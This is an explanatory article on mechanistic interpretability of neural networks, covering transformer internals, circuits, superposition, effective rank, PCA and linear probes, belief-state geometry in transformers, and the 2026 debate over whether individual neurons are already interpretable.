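# Mechanistic interpretability of neural networks: finding low-rank structure and recovering learned algorithms

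## What does mechanistic interpretability try to recover from a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes it as reverse engineering "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". These algorithms emerge during training rather than being written by hand. Engineers choose a network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs are good enough, so the network may work very well while its makers have little idea how.

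Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that how networks learn is hard to understand because it is complex, not because it is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and activation. The same is true of a trained network, which has far too many weights and activations to make sense of in raw form.

### Weights, neurons and activations

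A neural network performs many simple arithmetic operations in units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the notation of *Better neural network expressivity* (Bakaev, Hertrich and colleagues, 2025), a neuron with inputs xᵢ, weights aᵢ and bias b computes ReLU(b + Σ aᵢxᵢ). With weights 1 and −1 and no bias, a neuron turns the inputs 5 and 3 into 2, and the inputs 3 and 5 into 0. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

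A network's neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from an input, change with every input. It helps to treat one layer's activations as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another, and the simplest kind of direction is a single neuron.

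### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the design step by step. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table called the embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

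A layer has two parts, the first of which is a set of attention heads that move information between positions. For each position i, a head compares a "query" vector computed from that position with "key" vectors computed from position i and all earlier ones. It converts the resulting scores into positive fractions Aᵢⱼ that sum to one, then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼW to the residual stream at position i, where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix of learned weights. The fractions determine which positions the information comes from, and W determines what the head copies and in what form.

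The other part is the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, which Ferrando and colleagues call a "feedforward network"), which works on one position at a time. Each neuron u computes an activation nᵤ from the residual stream, and the layer adds Σᵤ nᵤwᵤ back, where wᵤ is neuron u's fixed output vector. Each neuron acts roughly as a detector that adds its output vector to the stream when a particular pattern occurs.

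After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Every part of the network adds its output to the final vector, so apart from the effect of a rescaling step called layer normalisation, each logit is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues note that this lets a researcher measure how much any single part contributes directly to a prediction. This measurement leaves out indirect contributions, where one part changes what a later part does.

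### Reverse engineering a program nobody wrote

Elhage and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Olah extends the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). A network's parameters (its weights and biases) correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its activations to the computer's memory. Neurons or directions in activation space correspond to variables. A weight means little until one knows what the activations at both of its ends represent, just as y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for.

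Olah argues for studying a network's parameters rather than just watching it run, because there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token prompts, and the parameters are a finite description of what the network does on all of them. Reading them is like reading a compiled program, except that a trained network never had source code with variables that somebody chose and named, so nothing guarantees that a short, readable version exists.

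The variables in this picture are features, which are properties of the input, or of an intermediate result, that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Networks often represent features as directions in activation space. Olah concedes that a satisfying definition is hard to give. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat", but counting only properties that people can name would exclude anything the network represents that people have no word for.

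This programme goes back to work on image recognition by Chris Olah, who coined the field's name, and a group then at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and the weights between them, one at a time. They found neurons that respond to curves in a particular orientation, and traced how the network builds them. The weights from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one form a small grid, with the positive weights arranged along the shape of a curve. In effect, the later neuron detects pieces of curve at the positions where they would appear in a whole curve. Deeper in the network, they found a car detector that uses features for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

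Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Later researchers use the word a little more broadly, for the network parts and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Someone can know which parts matter for a behaviour without knowing what they compute. Recovering an algorithm also requires stating its sequence of steps and matching each intermediate result to some part of the network.

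*Zoom In* also reported that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem the field has worked on ever since. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, which they called superposition.

### The same behaviour from different algorithms

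We cannot tell which algorithm a network runs from its behaviour alone. For example, two very small networks can both take two numbers, a and b, and return the larger one, but use different algorithms to do so.

The difference network uses the formula b + ReLU(a − b), which Bakaev and colleagues give with different variable names. It starts with b and adds the amount, if any, by which a exceeds b. The averaging network uses (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, a formula from *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016). It takes the midpoint of the two numbers and adds half the distance between them. Computing the absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, since |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

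| Network | a = 5, b = 3 | a = 3, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: b + ReLU(a − b) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Averaging: (a + b)/2 + ½[ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)] | 4 + ½(2 + 0) = 5 | 4 + ½(0 + 2) = 5 |

The outputs agree for every pair of numbers, so no test of inputs against outputs can tell the networks apart. The intermediate values differ. The averaging network passes through 4, the midpoint, and nothing in the difference network's formula corresponds to that. (The terms b and (a + b)/2 reach the output directly here. If they too had to pass through ReLU neurons, the networks would need three and four neurons instead of one and two.)

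The same is true of larger cases. In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) used a computer-assisted search to find networks that exactly compute the maximum of five, six, seven and eight numbers. Rueß and colleagues had independently found such networks for up to ten numbers, with different formulas. For eight numbers, their formula combines sums of three pairwise maxima, while Wang and Basu's combines sums of four. Both groups constructed their networks mathematically instead of training them, so the results show that one function can have several quite different implementations, but not which of them training would produce.

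The example also shows how mechanistic interpretability differs from input attribution, an older and still popular family of methods that score each part of the input by its influence on the output. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Perturbation methods remove or alter an input and measure the change in the output. At a = 5, b = 3, the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b in both networks, because they compute the same function and the gradient depends only on the function.

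Attribution scores help explain why a model made a particular decision, whereas mechanistic work aims to explain how the model solves a general class of problems, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Ferrando and colleagues report that attribution helps developers find biases and debug failures, but that popular attribution methods often disagree with one another and can be insensitive to changes in the model they are supposed to explain.

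### Three kinds of claim

Claims about a network's internals vary in strength, and much confusion comes from treating a weak claim as a strong one. The weakest claim is that a structure is present, meaning that some quantity can be read off the activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses the structure, so changing it changes the output in the expected way. The strongest is that the structure is part of an algorithm that accounts for all the steps from input to output.

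Suppose somebody adds a spare neuron to the difference network. The neuron computes ReLU(a + b), but its outgoing weight is zero, so deleting it would not change the network's output. For positive inputs, its activation is exactly the sum of a and b. A researcher who looked for that sum would find it with perfect accuracy, and might wrongly conclude that this network averages too, because the averaging network relies on the midpoint, which is half the sum. Real cases are less stark but carry the same risk. Researchers often use probes, small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that simple probes detect correlations rather than causes.

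Both networks contain the neuron ReLU(a − b). Setting its activation to zero when a = 5 and b = 3 lowers the difference network's output from 5 to 3 and the averaging network's from 5 to 4. Either drop proves that the network uses the neuron, but because both networks use it, this fact can't identify the algorithm. That requires a hypothesis about all the steps, precise enough to predict 3 in one case and 4 in the other.

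*Zoom In* mixes all of these in its seven arguments for curve detectors. Four concern what makes the neurons fire: images optimised to excite them contain curves, photographs that excite them contain curves, artificial curves excite them, and rotating an image shifts the response from one detector to the next. These four are good evidence of presence. A fifth argument concerns use: neurons in the next layer that respond to circles and spirals draw on the curve detectors as one would expect. The other two concern the algorithm. Olah and colleagues read a procedure for detecting curves off the weights, then set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand to follow it, and the replacement closely mimicked the original neurons.

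Rebuilding part of a network from one's own description of it is a demanding test that few explanations would pass. Still, the result covers one family of neurons in an early layer. Olah and colleagues say they do not understand what many of the smaller weights in the circuit do, and they cannot fully rule out rare cases in which the neurons fire for something else. Their evidence that the network uses the detectors comes from reading connections to the next layer, which is weaker evidence than showing that the network's final answers depend on them.

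### What recovery is for

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other goal with it. The goals they list include watching AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, predicting what a model will do in untested situations, and editing its parameters to change how it behaves. There is also a scientific motive, because a network that predicts protein structures better than any human-designed tool presumably represents something about proteins that biologists do not yet know.

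These goals require claims of different strengths. A warning system might work with a structure that is merely present, as long as it stays reliably tied to the danger. Editing requires a stronger claim. Suppose an engineer tries to make each of the small networks above return the smaller number by reversing the sign of the ReLU terms. This works in the averaging network, where 5 and 3 give 4 − 1 = 3. In the difference network, the same edit gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is neither input.

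Researchers disagree about how much of a large model anyone needs to recover for such purposes. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes moving from searching for a full interpretable decomposition of a model to asking what a given technique can do.

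## Why would high-dimensional activations have low-rank structure?

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that researchers in this field often study, has a residual stream of 768 numbers at each token position. One such list is hard to interpret by looking at it, but a large collection of them may follow a pattern that takes far fewer numbers to describe. The simplest such pattern is low rank.

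### Rank and effective rank

Suppose a researcher records 1,000 activations and stacks them as the rows of a 1,000 × 768 matrix, and every row is a mixture of the same two directions, u and v, so that row i equals aᵢu + bᵢv. The matrix has 768,000 entries, but it can be rebuilt from u, v and the 1,000 pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ), which are only 3,536 numbers. This matrix has rank 2. In general, the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of directions needed to build all its rows. Building all its columns takes the same number.

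Real activations are noisy, and even a little noise in every coordinate would raise the rank of the example to 768, although the two directions would still account for nearly all the variance. Researchers therefore use an effective rank, which counts only the directions that account for much of the variance. They find the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they vary most, and so on, and record each direction's share pᵢ of the total variance.

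There are several ways to turn these shares into one number, and they can disagree badly. Suppose that, after the noise, two directions account for 49% of the variance each and the other 766 split the remaining 2% equally:

| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 768 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the variance | 2 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 385 |
| Participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ² | 2.08 |
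| Exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | 2.48 |

An effective rank is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how it was defined. It also describes only the structure present in the activations, not which directions the network uses, because the network may depend on a direction with very little variance.

### Reasons to expect few directions

If later layers use only k numbers from an activation, k directions are enough to carry them. For example, a network that adds two long numbers digit by digit might have to pass on only the current digit and whether to carry a one, which takes two directions. If later layers read those two numbers as weighted sums of the activation, changes perpendicular to both sets of weights don't affect those layers. The activations can therefore be low-rank, but they don't have to be, because nothing in particular makes training remove variation in directions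 that later layers don't read.

Attention heads have a firmer limit on rank because each head in GPT-2 small works with vectors of only 64 numbers. It multiplies the residual stream by a 768 × 64 matrix W_Q to get queries and by another, W_K, to get keys. Leaving aside biases and a constant scale, the score between positions i and j is xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ. The product W_QW_Kᵀ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because W_Q and W_K each have only 64 columns. The matrix that determines what a head copies also has rank at most 64, since it is the product of a 768 × 64 value matrix and a 64 × 768 output matrix. A head's contribution to the residual stream therefore stays within the same 64 dimensions for any text, again leaving aside biases.

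This limit applies to each head individually. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and 12 × 64 = 768, so the heads in one layer can together write to all 768 dimensions of the residual stream.

### Features as directions

A more general reason to expect simple structure is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. An activation is then a sum Σ α_f d_f, where d_f is the direction for feature f and α_f is the feature's strength. If the hypothesis holds for a feature such as "this is about France", a researcher can measure the feature with a weighted sum of the activation's entries and strengthen it by adding more of d_f to the activation.

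Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture favours low-rank structure even though the network is highly nonlinear. Attention heads' output-value matrices and the unembedding matrix act on the residual stream linearly, so they can only read it through weighted sums. Suppose one of them reads the France feature as w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector of weights. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should give the same reading, so any difference between their activations must be perpendicular to w. The part of the activation that matters for this feature therefore lies in a subspace that depends on the weights and is the same in every context.

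The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its premise. Saurez and colleagues assume that a linear part of the network can read the feature, and conclude that what it reads lies in a fixed subspace. The proof does not show that any particular feature can be read linearly. MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to what they read, so several neurons together could detect a feature that has no single direction.

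They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP. In one run the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. The activations contained the information, but a weighted sum could not extract it. In other runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the model did arrange the numbers in an orderly circle, and the probe succeeded.

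They also tested whether the activation for a word such as "France" points in the same direction as activations for phrases that describe France without naming it. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, the word matched descriptions of its own class better than those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence of shared directions, though it falls well short of showing that the directions are identical.

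### Why the whole cloud can still be high-rank

The activations of a language model, taken together, may still have high rank. The residual stream carries the word itself, its position, its grammatical role, the topic, guesses about the next word and much else. Each might take only a few directions, but together they can take many. If a model had 1,000 features, each with its own direction, and only one were ever active at a time, each activation would lie along a single feature's direction, but a matrix of many such 768-dimensional activations could easily have full rank.

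Nonlinear functions can also raise the rank without adding any information. If three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) from a single number x, their activations for x = 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so the rank is 3, although only x varied. With a hundred such neurons, the rank could be 100. So a high rank does not prove that a layer is doing something complicated.

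### More features than dimensions

Low rank does not prove that there are few features, because superposition may pack many of them into a few dimensions. For example, a toy model that Anthropic researchers published in 2022 is trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, training can arrange the five feature directions as a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

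The compressed activation is h = Σxᵢdᵢ, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The model estimates that strength as ReLU(dᵢ·h + b). If each direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the products dᵢ·h are 1 for feature 1, cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. The 0.31 is interference, a false reading for features that are absent. A bias b of −0.31 brings it down to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative values.

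| Active features | dᵢ·h for features 1 to 5 | Estimates after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias also lowers the correct estimate from 1 to 0.69. Training can restore it to 1 by lengthening the directions to about 1.2 and lowering the bias to about −0.45. The last row shows a worse problem. When features 1 and 3 are both active, their sum points in the direction of feature 2, so the model detects only feature 2, which is inactive.

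Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 2% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If features are active most of the time, the model does better by giving two of them a dimension each and dropping the rest. Superposition works better with more dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so a great many directions can fit with little interference.

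Finding polysemantic neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that fires for both cats and cars, is not enough to establish superposition. Superposition would produce such neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some features must share. But an Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives three other ways they can arise. The simplest is for features to have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) fit into two neurons with no overlap, but each neuron still responds to both. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when the network represents features nonlinearly, or when its representations are not built out of features.

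### Low-rank, sparse and curved

"Simple structure" can thus mean several things, and a method that finds one may miss another.

| Kind of structure | Directions one input uses | Directions all inputs use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank | Few | The same few | 1,000 mixtures of u and v |
| Sparse | Few | Many, varying with the input | 1,000 features, one active at a time |
| Curved | Few, in restricted combinations | The same few | The numbers 0 to 96 around a circle |

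Rank is a good summary only of low-rank structure. Sparse activations can have high rank, and sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find their many directions. The circle has rank 2, but its rank doesn't show that the points form a ring on which 96 sits next to 0. A network that works modulo 97 can use that adjacency, which a single straight direction would lose by putting the two numbers at opposite ends.

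The kinds also mix. In the pentagon, the activations have rank 2 and the five features are sparse.

### Are neurons already clean?

For several years, most of the field took polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition and looked for better units than neurons. Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued against this view in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It mainly argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the classic examples.

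One example came from *Zoom In*, where a car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought this stored the car feature so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that nobody seems to have published another circuit with the same structure. He also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

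The essay attributes the illegible last layer of InceptionV1 to the network's design. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car. Under superposition, unrelated things should share a neuron when a network has too few neurons, so this is evidence against superposition, at least for this network.

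Cammarata proposes an alternative, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

The most quoted numbers are for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Its neurons can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations. A negative activation adds the neuron's output vector with the sign reversed, so Cammarata treats the two signs, or "poles", separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable,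 using weaker tools on an older model.

Cammarata says these estimates are preliminary. They depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic that also responds to voyages and steam engines could be counted as having one job or three. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. Cammarata presents the figure as a rough guide and included it partly because early reviewers wanted a number.

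The replies were mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the public would get an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports his complaint that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata conceded that some readers had gone too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

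Better evidence followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%.

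Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which should be easy to distinguish for a neuron with a narrow subject. In a harder test, they ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone. They still say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

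In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the name "John" in both cases, so part of the dispute is whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

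The most direct challenge comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of models without experts, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them. inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's test left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

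This result does not contradict the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. A neuron can have one clear function and still be one of 286,000 involved in processing a single word. But the result makes the estimate less reassuring, since an algorithm also has to specify how all those neurons work together. It is also unclear which models the findings cover. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks some of Goodfire's work should carry over to the leading labs' private models, but notes that nobody outside those labs can check.

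Even if each neuron responded to a single clear feature, researchers would still need to study directions in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and each adds its output vector to the same 768 dimensions. At most 768 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' outputs overlap.

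## How are low-dimensional subspaces found in activations?

Researchers first run a network on many inputs and record its activations at one layer, usually at one token position. This gives a matrix with one row per input. They then look for a few directions that carry the information of interest. The main methods differ in how much the researcher has to know beforehand. Principal component analysis needs only the activations. A difference of means or a linear probe also needs labels, and regression onto a predicted geometry needs a theory of what the network should represent.

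### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to find the directions of greatest variance used to calculate an effective rank. PCA subtracts the average activation from each row of the activation matrix and factors the resulting matrix M by singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal components, each of length 1. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and component i accounts for a share sᵢ²/Σsⱼ² of the variance. Multiplying M by the first k columns of V reduces each activation to k coordinates.

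PCA is good for exploring because it needs no labels, but it ranks directions by variance, which is not the same as importance. Suppose a layer has three numbers, and we record it for two inputs from class A and two from class B:

| Class | Activation | Coordinate on first component | Coordinate on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| A | (−10, 1, 0) | −10 | 1 |
| B | (10, −1, 0) | 10 | −1 |
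| B | (−10, −1, 0) | −10 | −1 |

The singular values are 20, 2 and 0, so the first component holds 400/404, or 99%, of the variance. It takes the values 10 and −10 in both classes, so it doesn't distinguish them. A researcher who kept only enough components for 95% of the variance would discard the second component, which is the only one that separates the classes.

### Difference of means and linear probes

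When the activations are labeled with two classes, the simplest method is to subtract one class's average activation from the other's. Here that gives (0, 1, 0) − (0, −1, 0) = (0, 2, 0), which lies along the right axis. With more than two classes, you can subtract the average of all the class means from each class mean. Saurez and colleagues did this with the activations for class names, such as countries, to remove what the classes have in common.

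This works if everything else averages out. Suppose instead that each class has four inputs, and the first number is 10 for three As and one B, and −10 for the other four inputs. The class means become (5, 1, 0) and (−5, −1, 0), and their difference, (10, 2, 0), points mostly along the wrong axis. Splitting the inputs halfway between the means now misclassifies two of the eight.

A linear probe avoids this problem by choosing the direction that best predicts the label. It computes w·a + b from an activation a, and training adjusts w and b to minimize the prediction error. In the unbalanced example, w = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0 give exactly 1 for every A and −1 for every B. The weight vectors of several probes span a subspace.

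Linear probes miss anything that a weighted sum can't extract. If class A sits at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes have a mean of zero and no linear probe classifies more than three of the four points correctly. Probes can also overfit. If each activation has 768 dimensions, a probe can fit any labels, even random ones, on 700 activations, as long as none of the activations is a linear combination of the others.

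### Predicting a geometry in advance

Regression can test a whole shape if a theory predicts where each activation should lie. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with small transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. Somebody who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state but can work out a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is the belief state.

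For example, one process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, so its three states are "0 is next", "1 is next" and "a random bit is next". At first each has probability 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. Either the process was due to emit a 1 (probability 1/3), or it was due to emit a random bit that came out as 1 (probability 1/6). The first explanation is twice as likely, so the new belief assigns probability 2/3 to "a random bit is next" and 1/3 to "0 is next". If another 1 follows, that second 1 must have been the random bit, so a 0 is certain to come next.

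In general, after token x, the belief η (a row of probabilities over the process's states) becomes η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). Entry i, j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token, without showing it the beliefs. They recorded its 64-dimensional residual stream and used least squares to fit b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the activation and b is the correct belief for that input. The fit gave a plane in which the activations closely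 reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

The result passed several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Shai and colleagues found the predicted geometry in the joined activations of all the layers, but not in any single layer. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. So the network represents distinctions that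 matter only for later tokens.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer builds the Mess3 fractal. PCA on the activations between the attention and MLP layers showed a different fractal, and the belief geometry appears after the MLP layer. Attention processes earlier tokens in parallel, so it can't update a belief one token at a time. Instead, it adds a separate correction for each earlier token. In one model, each step further back multiplied the weight by about 0.55.

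### Baselines and the number of dimensions

A probe can fit labels by chance, so only its accuracy on held-out inputs counts. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, for example, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) predicted calendar years from the principal components of word vectors. When they used as many components as training years, the training error vanished but the error on held-out years peaked.

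Held-out accuracy still doesn't prove that the network learned anything, because the information may already be easy to read from the input. A random-network baseline checks for this by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on four-state hidden Markov models and recovered beliefs about the hidden state with a held-out R² of 0.93, 0.85 or 0.78, depending on how much the tokens revealed about it. These scores don't strongly support belief geometry, because probes on untrained transformers did about as well, and probes given only the last four tokens did as well or better. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports the same problem with a network for designing molecules, where a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one.

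The evidence for the original Mess3 result is stronger because the fractal emerged only during training. A high R² alone would not have been enough to support the result.

The researcher also has to choose how many dimensions to keep. A common rule is to keep enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance, but this threshold is arbitrary and fails in the example with classes A and B. The number of dimensions is more informative when a theory predicts it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens. A network that tracked every combination of states jointly would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions (135 for 95% of the variance), while one that tracked each process separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number needed for 95% of the variance fell from about 100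 to 11, which rules out the joint version.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) shows how easily PCA can mislead in both directions. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed occasionally, always to a neighbour on a ring. A new transformer trained on this text represented beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. However, a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41, so most of the score did not come from the ring structure.

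The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring in the first two principal components, but this was an artefact. Just after a switch, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour, so averaging made neighbouring states look more similar. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from those two components.

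However, Jerpelea found a real ring elsewhere by fitting the averages μᵢ with two directions, u and v, so that μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8). This fit accounted for 38% of the variance between the averages, and the true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Trying every order is a kind of random-label baseline, and neither control model passed this test.

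There is less evidence of belief geometry in models trained on ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or a similar shape. In five of 13 candidate groups, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups met this criterion, but Levinson calls the findings preliminary. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports curved belief surfaces in pretrained models, so far only for numerical tasks.

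### Circles for days and months

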